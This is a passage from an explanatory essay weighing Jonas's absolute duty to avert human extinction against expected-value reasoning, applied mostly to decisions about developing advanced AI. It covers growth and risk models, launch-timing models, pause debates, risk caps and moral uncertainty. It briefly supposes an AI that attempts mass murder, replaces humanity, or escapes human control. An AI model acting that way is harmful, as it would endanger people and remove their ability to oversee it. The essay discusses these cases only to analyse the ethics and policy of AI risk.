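With α at 1 and β at 2, as in the simulation, doubling *A* doubles the risk if people consume everything. If they keep their consumption where it was, *x* halves and the risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it falls by half. Holding consumption constant as *A* grows reduces the risk only when β is greater than α, which the model assumes.

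As in Charles Jones's model of AI and growth, people give up more for safety as they become richer. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution and economic growth. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if η is above 1, which puts an upper limit on the welfare from consumption. Otherwise, even the policy that people judge best eventually leads to extinction.

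In the simulation, the risk today is 0.1% a year and begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of surviving for good. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain that would disappear if the jump itself carried a risk of more than about 1.1%.

Advanced AI may well pose what the model calls *transition risk*, which comes from developing something new, as opposed to state risk, which comes from having it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the example of building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact". If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments faster brings the danger forward without changing its total. Speed adds risk if running several at once makes each one more dangerous, and reduces risk if it makes each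 one less dangerous. If transition risk were the only concern, never running the experiments would be safest.

A good response by governments can make faster development preferable, because one safety measure may cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects against every virology laboratory in a city, however many there are. But this advantage is limited, because other measures, such as protective equipment, must be provided for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave open how speed affects transition risk.

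Their result for state risk also depends on progress being balanced. It does not cover speeding up AI while the methods for controlling it develop at their old pace. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly, but extinction is certain if technology outruns the timetable.

Most of the criticism has been of the assumption that governments respond well. According to an online *Summary* of David Thorstad's work, he found the risk Kuznets curve an unconvincing reason to expect safer centuries ahead, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that he was criticising an earlier draft. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restricts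 the result to an economy "with humans still in charge" and able to coordinate. That restriction matters a great deal for AI because one of the dangers is that people lose the power to set safety policy.

In the abstract of a December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but it gives much less support to speeding up the one technology people fear most.

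### How long to wait

A society can also develop a technology later, after making it safer. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching an advanced AI with the other dangers that accumulate during a delay. To maximize humanity's chance of survival, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than that year's other dangers lower the chance of surviving until then. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

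Suppose the other dangers amount to 0.1% a year until launch, a successful launch ends them, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk every year. If the launch risk starts at 10%, the best time to launch is in about 22 years, when the risk has fallen to just under 1%. A person with a lexical duty to humanity's existence must wait until then, but no longer, because further delay would add more danger than it removes.

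In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, if they care only about those already alive. He compares superintelligence with risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and objects to comparing it with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that people could control might cure disease and reverse ageing.

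His first model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds as they aged, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching at once then increases expected lifespan whenever *p* is below about 97%, by the same calculation that gave a limit of about 91% for 400 extra years.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting for safety research. In his model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before launch. The table shows the results of his formula for the same rate of safety progress as before, alongside the best launch times for humanity's survival.

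| Risk if launched today | Wait that gives humanity the best chance of survival | Wait that gives living people the longest expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 years | None |
| 20% | 29 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 38 years | 9 years |

The people in the two columns agree on all the facts and differ only in what they are trying to protect. At a 10% risk, that difference determines whether they launch today or a generation from now.

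Bostrom's death rate probably makes waiting look more harmful than it is. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population each year, roughly a third of the 2.5% in his model. A constant 2.5% rate gives the right average lifespan but overstates deaths in the first few years. With the actual death rate and a 10% launch risk, the formula gives an optimal wait of about four years instead of an immediate launch.

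He tests several changes to the model. Giving less weight to later years usually favours a longer wait, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life but barely reduces the weight of dying soon. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, the same change favours launching sooner. He also lets each extra year add a little less value than the one before, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. With the degree of caution he takes from health economics, the 97% limit in the first model falls only to about 93%. Someone who would refuse an even chance of 1,400 years or immediate death must value that long life at less than twice an ordinary one, and many people may feel that way.

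Safety research may also speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore often favours moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He prefers to let test results determine the launch date instead of fixing it in advance, so that people launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it fails.

The best launch date differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the very poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait further. These differences between people raise the same difficulty about consent as Jones's model.

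In one respect the calculation is even further from Jonas than its high limits suggest, because it counts only expected years of life. It therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could stand for either. Someone who objects to accepting the certain deaths, or who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the deaths, will reject this equivalence.

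Counting future people greatly lowers the extinction risk that would be justified. Giving eight billion people another 1,360 years each is worth about 150 billion ordinary lives. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, and later generations could have the treatment in any case, that gain justifies a risk of only about 1 in 67,000. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had also planned to analyse timing from a standpoint that includes future people but set that analysis aside, and he does not offer the paper as a complete guide to policy.

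Some readers have nevertheless taken it as a case for haste. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls its accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and writes about the chance that AI will kill him before he is 65, so not everyone who opposes a rush is thinking mainly of distant generations.

### The reasoning behind public positions on AI

Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, come closest to Jonas. They take from him the principle that humanity must exist, and hold that "survival must precede flourishing" when people decide what values to build into AI systems. They argue that choosing extinction would remove the people who choose, and all values with them. Like Jonas's argument from responsibility, this doesn't show that the loss would be bad. Nor can a government use the principle to decide whether to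 build a system that might cause one catastrophe and prevent another.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, demands a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. This is a precautionary principle that, like the Wingspread version, puts the burden of proof on developers. It isn't an absolute duty, because new evidence can end the ban. Requiring public support partly addresses Jonas's complaint about consent, though only people now alive can give that support.

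Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want a global ban, but for a simpler reason. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, expected-value reasoning is enough to justify the ban, without an absolute duty. According to Bostrom, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

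In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a legal argument that starts from much weaker evidence. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction from AI, but think general agreement that the risk is not zero is enough. They argue that the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI before anyone has proved the danger.

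Neil Manson objects that a ban might also lead to catastrophe. His objection would apply if any risk above zero could trigger a ban, but the obligation defended here is to *mitigate* the threat, and a state could meet it by inspecting AI companies without stopping them. The argument is therefore more persuasive as a case against doing nothing than as a case for prohibition. It also depends on a legal reading of the precautionary principle that lawyers still dispute.

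In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an extremely powerful AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, to whom Pearl Buck attributed the limit of three in a million. Somebody would still have to choose the highest acceptable probability. If refusing the technology is also dangerous, a limit that considers only the technology's risk is a poor rule. Under a limit of three in a million, the society in the worked case would have to refuse a technology with a 1% risk and keep to its present course, which has a 5% risk. AI companies also have no theory for calculating the probability that is as well understood as the one behind the 1946 calculation.

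Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI progress but not a ban in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for its competitors. Amodei's position is much closer to weighing risks against benefits than to Jonas's position, because someone who thought no benefit could justify the risk would have no reason to continue at any pace.

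Müller and Spielkamp reject the whole calculation in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. They argue that multiplying a guessed probability by an almost unlimited number of future people gives false precision and lets a speculative danger override the rights of people alive now. They add that rights violations might also lead to catastrophe, by weakening democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against serious threats, and that forecasters tend to neglect this path.

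Their objection to the arithmetic is fair when the probability and the future population are both guesses. But Jones's results for existing people show that the argument for taking extinction seriously doesn't need trillions of future people. Their own position also contains something close to an absolute duty, since they hold that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. A lexical duty to prevent extinction would override those rights just as expected value might. Someone who wants to make both the duty and the rights absolute has to say which gives way when they conflict.

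### Estimates of the risk

Published estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction range from well under 1% to near certainty. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and specialists in AI risk how likely this was by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38% and the specialists' was 3%.

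In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and the average was about 16% because a minority gave very high figures. Since the question covered loss of power as well as extinction, the two surveys didn't measure quite the same thing. Both are several years old in a field that has changed quickly, and they are better evidence of how far people disagree than of what researchers believe now.

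Druzin and colleagues cite another survey from 2022, in which over a third of researchers in language technology thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Many people might survive such a war, so this isn't an estimate of extinction risk. The researchers may also have thought such a catastrophe was possible without thinking it was likely.

These estimates differ enough to reverse the decision in the worked case. If the present course carries a 5% risk that AI would remove, both the lexical duty and expected value favour developing AI when *p* is 0.38% or 3%. The researchers' median of 5% is exactly at the lexical duty's limit, and their average of about 16% is too high for either rule. Müller and Spielkamp point out that such figures are personal judgements about something unprecedented, so nobody can check them against similar cases.

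The risk of extinction without advanced AI is just as uncertain. In the 2022 forecasts, the median probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Subtracting the AI figures, which is only a rough method with medians, leaves about 0.6% and 3% for everything else. What a lexical duty requires would therefore depend on comparing two small probabilities, neither of which anybody knows well.

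### Can a delay be undone?

The most common argument for waiting is that people can end a delay but can't reverse an extinction caused by launching an unsafe technology. If they wait ten years and find that the technology was safe, they have lost only ten years of its benefits.

Bostrom replies that many people won't live to see the delay end. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die in ten years, and for them the loss is permanent. Defenders of delay can answer that a superintelligence might not cure ageing quickly, or at all, and that humanity would survive those deaths as it has survived all earlier ones.

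Even on Bostrom's own terms, a delay can be worthwhile despite the deaths. About 8% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year wait. If all of them would otherwise have received the treatment, the delay is still worthwhile for existing people when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. If only humanity's survival counts, and the other dangers to it total 0.1% a year, the delay needs to lower that chance by only about one point.

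A more serious reply is that a temporary ban may become permanent. Bostrom compares this risk to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, officials may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are healthy and in no hurry. A worldwide ban would leave no country free to continue, and a government strong enough to enforce it might become tyrannical. If humanity permanently lost most of its prospects in this way, that would itself count as an existential catastrophe, so the lexical duty would have to cover this danger too.

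But unlike extinction, a ban is permanent only if something prevents every later generation from lifting it. That could happen, though Bostrom thinks competition between countries and companies would probably prevent an endless postponement unless one power controlled the decision.

Conditions may change during a pause. Computer hardware could improve, so that AI advances much faster when work resumes. Development might also move to less careful companies, hostile states or secret military programmes. Any of these changes could raise *p*, in which case a duty to protect humanity would count against the pause. Supporters of a ban can answer that these are reasons to design it well, for example by limiting computer chips as well as AI research, and that without a pause, competition also pushes companies to take risks.

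The form of the delay therefore matters as much as its length. A leading developer can use its head start for extra tests and stop waiting whenever a competitor catches up, which requires no new enforcement powers. Bostrom finds this the most attractive kind of pause, but notes that the leading companies are only months apart. A pause of several years would need agreement between governments, and an agreement that is harder to evade is also harder to end.

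## Ways of combining the duty with expected value

Many people would refuse a 5% risk of human extinction for a 10% better world, but would not abandon a vaccine over a one-in-a-trillion risk of causing it. Jonas's duty fits the first judgement and expected value fits the second. Holding both judgements consistently requires giving up part of each view, and philosophers and economists have proposed four ways to do so.

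### A rule that consequentialists should follow

People who judge everything by its results can have good reason to follow a rule without calculating, because their calculations will sometimes be wrong. For example, a driver who stops at every red light will probably do better over a lifetime than one who works out each time whether the road is clear. Rendall defends Jonas's imperative as a rule of this kind in a 2017 workshop paper that he marked as an early draft. His University of Nottingham profile also describes a book he has been writing on the subject, provisionally titled *Gambling with the Globe*, whose goal is an "absolute prohibition" on world-destroying risks that rests on results and avoids "paranoid risk-aversion".

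Rendall claims that any theory that doesn't discount permanent harm to the future must give enormous weight to preventing it. A proper calculation would therefore count heavily against gambles with humanity's existence, and people don't need to repeat it each time. Officials allowed to recalculate each time might also take such gambles lightly, so he thinks it better to rule the gambles out. He cites Jonas's own phrase "pragmatic rule" in support of this reading.

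The argument draws on a German debate. Rendall cites the philosopher Micha Werner to support the claim that calculating in every case is neither practical nor necessary, and the utilitarian Dieter Birnbacher to support ruling the gambles out. In *Responsibility for Future Generations*, Birnbacher (2009) reads Jonas as telling people to avoid risks first and seize opportunities only afterwards. On the utilitarian view Birnbacher describes, humanity need not survive "at whatever cost", but the end of conscious life would be a moral disaster even if it came gently.

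Birnbacher also explains why people neglect the future. Future people can't reward or punish us, and we care less about statistical victims than about identified ones. He separates ideal norms from norms that real people can follow, and uses the distinction to limit what present generations must sacrifice. The distinction can also support a strict prohibition, if real people would misuse permission to weigh the risks. A project description from STIAS, a South African research institute, similarly suggests that Jonas's heuristic of fear may sometimes be a more reliable guide to catastrophic risk than expert cost-benefit analysis.

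Whether the rule produces better results depends on how often the calculations are wrong. Suppose officials face many choices like the worked case, and their analysts always put *p* at 1%, which makes developing look better by 8.9. In some cases *p* is really 50%, which makes developing worse by 45. Refusing every time gives better results on average if the analysts are wrong in this way in more than about one case in six.

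If officials learn that only one calculation in a hundred is that bad, they should drop the rule and trust their analysts. Like other pragmatic defences, Rendall's argument gives no reason to refuse a 1% risk when everyone knows *p*. It also weakens as success becomes more valuable. If success would produce a world worth 1,000, developing is worth 500 even when *p* is 50%, so it would still have the higher expected value despite the analysts' mistake.

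The main objection to the proposal is that consequentialists have no reason of their own to keep the rule once they trust a calculation that favours breaking it. *Ethik des Risikos* (2008), a German study of the ethics of risk, describes an older version of the dispute. John Stuart Mill thought that someone who lies for a passing advantage damages general trust in truthfulness, and so does more harm than good. John Harsanyi replied that a single lie is not enough to destroy that trust, so the temptation to lie remains. Similarly, a government that gambled openly with extinction and won would encourage others to do the same, but that gives it no reason to refuse a gamble nobody else would hear about.

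A more persuasive defence is that a recommendation to gamble is itself evidence of a mistake. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) uses this argument to support giving AI systems absolute constraints. An AI that attempted mass murder might have correctly worked out that this maximised expected value, but it is more likely that something had gone badly wrong with it. Suppose gambling with extinction is best in one case in 1,000, and analysts recognise every such case but also mistakenly recommend gambling in 2% of the others. About 95% of their recommendations to gamble would then be wrong, even though they would judge about 98% of all cases correctly.

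So people should be most suspicious of a calculation when it favors breaking the rule. This makes the rule much harder to set aside, but better checking could still make the calculation more likely to be right than wrong. Barrington also gives a reason for constraints that doesn't depend on mistakes. Constraints could stop an AI from replacing humanity with a much larger number of other beings for the sake of very valuable results. Jonas could accept that reason, but a consequentialist who thought the replacement would be better could not.

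Ord defends *global consequentialism*, which judges decision-making and character, as well as acts, by their results. A global consequentialist can say that governments should adopt the rule and train officials to obey it, while admitting that breaking it might occasionally be the best act. This position is coherent, but it makes the prohibition absolute only as a policy.

Rendall also limits which dangers the rule covers. He cites William Nordhaus's warning that people who treated extinction as infinitely bad might start wars to prevent barely visible shifts of power in the far future. Rendall accepts that the list of covered dangers will probably grow and that the rule will then forbid more, but says that extreme caution would be reasonable in a world full of such dangers and that the real problem might be technological development.

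### A cap on total extinction risk

Governments could instead cap the total risk. They would exclude any combination of projects that raised the chance of extinction above the cap, then choose among the rest by expected value. With a cap of 0.1% and a safe present course, the society in the worked case develops the technology if *p* is at most 0.1%. It refuses if *p* is 1%, even though expected value alone would permit any risk below 9.1%.

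A cap on risk keeps Jonas's view that no benefit can justify certain risks, and it allows ordinary trade-offs below the cap. But if the present course carries a 5% risk and developing the technology carries a 2% risk, neither option meets a cap of 0.1%. The society then needs a further rule, such as choosing the lower risk, which brings back the lexical duty.

Analysts would still have to discount carefully below the cap. Rendall (2019), in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, argues that even if our descendants will be richer on average across scenarios, we can't discount harms in the scenarios where they are poorer. Suppose there is a 95% chance that they will be ten times as rich as we are and a 5% chance that they will be half as rich. With η at 1, $100 of damage in the poor scenario should count as $200 before multiplying by its probability. An economist who discounted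 by average income would count it as about $10.

A shared risk budget deals with the problem of many small risks in Huemer's trilemma. With a total budget of 0.01%, a society can approve about 111 of the 1,000 projects that each carry a risk of 0.9 in a million. It should choose those that bring the most benefit for their risk, as in this smaller example.

| Project | Added extinction risk | Benefit | Benefit per one-in-a-million risk |
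|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 2 in a million | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Power source | 5 in a million | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Particle accelerator | 3 in a million | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Solvent | 1 in a million | $2 billion | $2 billion |

With a budget of ten in a million, the society approves everything except the solvent. By approving the accelerator, it accepts each one-in-a-million risk of extinction in return for $10 billion, so it acts as if extinction would cost no more than $10 quadrillion. By refusing the solvent, it acts as if extinction would cost at least $2 quadrillion. Economists call this implied value a *shadow price*. Any cap that makes people give up worthwhile projects implies one, because raising the cap slightly would bring a definite benefit for a definite extra risk.

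Supporters of a cap can say they never had a shadow price in mind and wanted only to limit the risk to which future people may be exposed. That is a different reason for the same choice, but they will have to weigh benefits against risks as soon as somebody proposes moving the cap. Jonas would avoid the shadow price by refusing all four projects.

The price also changes with the projects proposed, even though extinction is no worse than before. If someone proposes another vaccine, with a risk of three in a million and a benefit of $150 billion, it takes the accelerator's place, and the society now acts as if extinction cost at least $10 quadrillion. Someone who maximises expected value would prefer to fix the price and approve every project that is worth it at that price. Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of price controls and quantity limits supports this, because limits have the advantage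 when each extra unit does more damage than the last, whereas each extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction adds roughly the same expected loss. The best reason for a cap is therefore distrust of anyone who claims to know the price.

### Who would share out the budget

An authority would have to divide a worldwide risk budget among countries. Equal national shares would give Iceland as much as India, while equal shares per person would give India and China together over a third of the total. If the authority auctioned the shares, the richest bidders could buy permission to endanger everyone.

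Dividing the budget between generations is harder. If risk stayed at a cap of 1% a century, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 centuries. If the cap halved every century, the total risk for all time would stay below 2%, but the present century would use up half of it. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good", because most of the benefit comes soon and much of the expected harm falls on the distant future. A generation in charge of the budget would have the same reason to take more than its share of the risk.

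People would also have to agree on what counts against the budget. In the forum post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall observes that when nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity's existence. He thinks the same may happen with climate engineering and possibly with AI. A budget would do little good if governments excluded the most dangerous technology until every country depended on it.

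### Tonn's limit

One could derive the size of the cap from duties to future people. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) derives numerical limits on extinction risk from three qualitative obligations, which he calls the Fairness, Unfinished Business and Maintaining Options criteria. All the limits are at or below 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

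Even if extinction would prevent 10²⁰ future lives, a 10⁻²⁰ risk of it would be an expected loss of only one life. In the worked case, an expected-value maximiser would set the same limit by valuing extinction at about −10²¹. In practice, that valuation is almost as strict as Jonas's prohibition, but a large enough benefit would still justify risking extinction.

A cap of 10⁻²⁰ is nearly impossible to use, because the chance of a mistake in any safety argument is vastly greater than that, so almost any honest upper estimate of the risk would exceed the cap. Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, consider what society should do if estimates show that the risk already exceeds the acceptable level. They describe patterns of lower and upper probabilities of extinction over 1,000 years and set out a framework of philosophical views about obligations to future generations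 and the actions society might take. With a less extreme cap, the upper estimate could exceed the limit while the lower one didn't, and people would have to decide which should trigger action.

### Chichilnisky's axioms

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky changed the formula for expected value itself. In 2000 she proposed three axioms for choices that may involve a catastrophe.

- The ranking of options must depend on the values of their outcomes in a linear and continuous way.
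- The ranking must be sensitive to rare events.
- The ranking must be sensitive to frequent events.

A ranking is *insensitive* to rare events if, for any two options, there is some probability below which no event can affect which option is better. Expected value is insensitive when there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be. If developing the technology were completely safe, it would be better than the present course by 10, and it would still be better with an added chance of extinction below 1/11.

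Chichilnisky proved that her axioms require a score of the form

λ × (expected value) + (1 − λ) × Φ,

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. The term Φ (phi) is another average of the outcomes, but it puts all its weight on events whose probabilities shrink towards zero. Mathematicians call this kind of weighting a purely finitely additive measure.

Φ affects the result only if there is an infinite series of ever rarer events. If survival and extinction are the only two possibilities, the extra term drops out and the formula reduces to expected value. To apply the formula to the worked case, suppose the technology could end humanity through an infinite series of accidents, each less likely than the one before, and that Φ puts its weight on those accidents. Φ is then 0 for developing, however small *p* is, and 100 for the present course. Developing scores λ × 110 × (1 − *p*), and the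 present course scores 100.

If λ is 0.95, the society develops the technology when *p* is below about 4.3%. If λ is 10/11 or less, it refuses at every *p* above zero, as Jonas would. But if the improved world is worth 120, developing becomes acceptable even with λ at 0.9, provided *p* is below about 7.4%. In Chichilnisky's formula, as in Jonas's prohibition, part of the penalty for endangering humanity stays the same however small the danger. But a large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty, as it can in expected-value reasoning.

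The axioms don't determine λ. In this example, a society with a λ of 0.95 would accept a 4% risk, while one with a λ of 0.9 would refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk. The axioms also don't specify which rare events Φ should depend on. If the present course could also end in extinction through a series of ever rarer accidents, and Φ depends on circumstances in which both courses end that way, then Φ is 0 for both and the society is back to comparing expected values. The formula is closest to Jonas's duty when one option is completely safe.

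Chichilnisky used the same structure in 1996 for decisions about the distant future. She added a term for welfare in the very long run to a discounted sum of each generation's welfare. If the buried substance will kill everyone in 200 years, the long-run term falls to zero, so the loss still counts however high the discount rate. This works only if humanity could otherwise last indefinitely, because if it will die out eventually whatever people do, the long-run term is zero for every policy.

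### When people doubt which theory is right

Someone may also be unsure whether Jonas is right. They might give his duty a 10% chance of being correct and expected value the other 90%. One approach is to choose the option with the best average rating across the two theories, weighted by those probabilities. Rendall quotes the philosopher Ted Lockhart's phrase for this aim, to "maximize expected moral rightness".

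With *p* at 1%, developing is better than the present course by 8.9 according to expected value. Suppose that, on Jonas's theory, developing is wrong by some amount *D*. With 10% credence in Jonas's theory, the person should develop if 0.9 × 8.9 is greater than 0.1 × *D*, which is true when *D* is below about 80. But if the duty is absolute, no finite *D* is large enough to represent it. The person must then refuse, even if their credence in Jonas's theory is only one in a billion.

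Treating a breach of an absolute duty as infinitely wrong gives far too much influence to any unlikely theory that includes such a duty. Someone might give a little credence to an absolute duty never to withhold a cure from the dying, as well as to the duty to avert catastrophe. If the technology would provide a cure, developing it is infinitely wrong on one theory and refusing to develop it is infinitely wrong on the other, so averaging across the theories gives no answer. The person could instead rank the options by the chance of breaking an absolute duty, but ordinary benefits would then hardly ever affect the choice.

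One remedy is to act only on the theory that seems most likely to be true, but this can lead people to choose an option they think is probably worse. Rendall illustrates this with uncertainty about facts, using the example of a senator voting on whether to invade Iraq in 2003. She gives a 40% chance of being right to an adviser who thinks Saddam Hussein has dangerous weapons and is likely to use them, and 30% to each of two advisers whose accounts make peace the better policy. If she follows the most credible adviser, she votes for war, although she thinks there is a 60% chance that peace is better. Similarly, someone who thought expected value was the most likely theory could end up gambling with extinction, even if they believed that it was probably wrong and that all the other theories forbade the gamble.

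William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord discuss another remedy in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). When two theories have no common unit, people can rescale each theory's ratings so that both sets are equally spread out, and neither theory wins merely because its numbers are larger. If there are only two options, this amounts to a vote weighted by credence, so a person with 90% credence in expected value develops the technology.

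With more options, the method can favour a compromise. Suppose the society could also choose a slower programme, with a 0.1% risk of extinction and an expected value of 107. Someone with 60% credence in expected value and 40% in the duty rates the options under the duty by their chance of survival, then rescales both sets of ratings. The slower programme scores 0.50, ordinary development about zero and the present course −0.50. At 90% credence in expected value, ordinary development again scores highest.

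This seems a sensible way to reflect divided opinions, but it works only by giving the absolute duty a finite scale. Jonas could fairly object that this makes it a different theory from his. Adding an option nobody wants can also change the scales and so the result.

Nick Bostrom and Ord have suggested a different model, a *moral parliament* in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain. The 10% who represent Jonas's duty could never outvote the rest, but they might trade their votes on taxes and schools for a ban on the gravest risks. This suits a duty that applies to few decisions but matters enormously in those. But if the worked case were the only vote, the duty's delegates would have nothing to trade, and the majority would vote to develop the technology.

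A person could also ignore any theory in which they have very low credence. This keeps all their decisions from depending on a one-in-a-billion chance that Jonas is right, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the chance is 10%.

### Agreement on policy and agreement on reasons

The table compares a version of each proposal, assuming that the present course is safe and *p* is known. In the last column, the improved world is worth 1,000 instead of 110.

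| Proposal | *p* of 3 in a million | *p* of 1% | *p* of 10% | *p* of 10%, larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against gambling, followed strictly | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cap of 0.1% | Develop | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Chichilnisky's formula, λ at 0.95 | Develop | Develop | Refuse | Develop |
| Rescaled theories, 90% expected value | Develop | Develop | Refuse | Develop |

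Everyone refuses a 10% risk for the ordinary prize, so people who accept different theories could sign the same treaty. They may also support prevention for reasons that have little to do with Jonas or expected value. *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (Tonn and Tonn, 2025) argues that the values many clinicians express in their daily care of patients support preventing extinction as a project of medicine.

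Such agreement is useful because governments can limit a dangerous technology without first settling what makes extinction bad. But it may not last when circumstances change. If engineers reduce the risk from 10% to 1%, some of the treaty's supporters will want to withdraw, while others will still think the danger far too great. Larger potential benefits from the technology would divide them too. Negotiators who expect such changes have reason to agree in advance on who may lift the ban and on what evidence.
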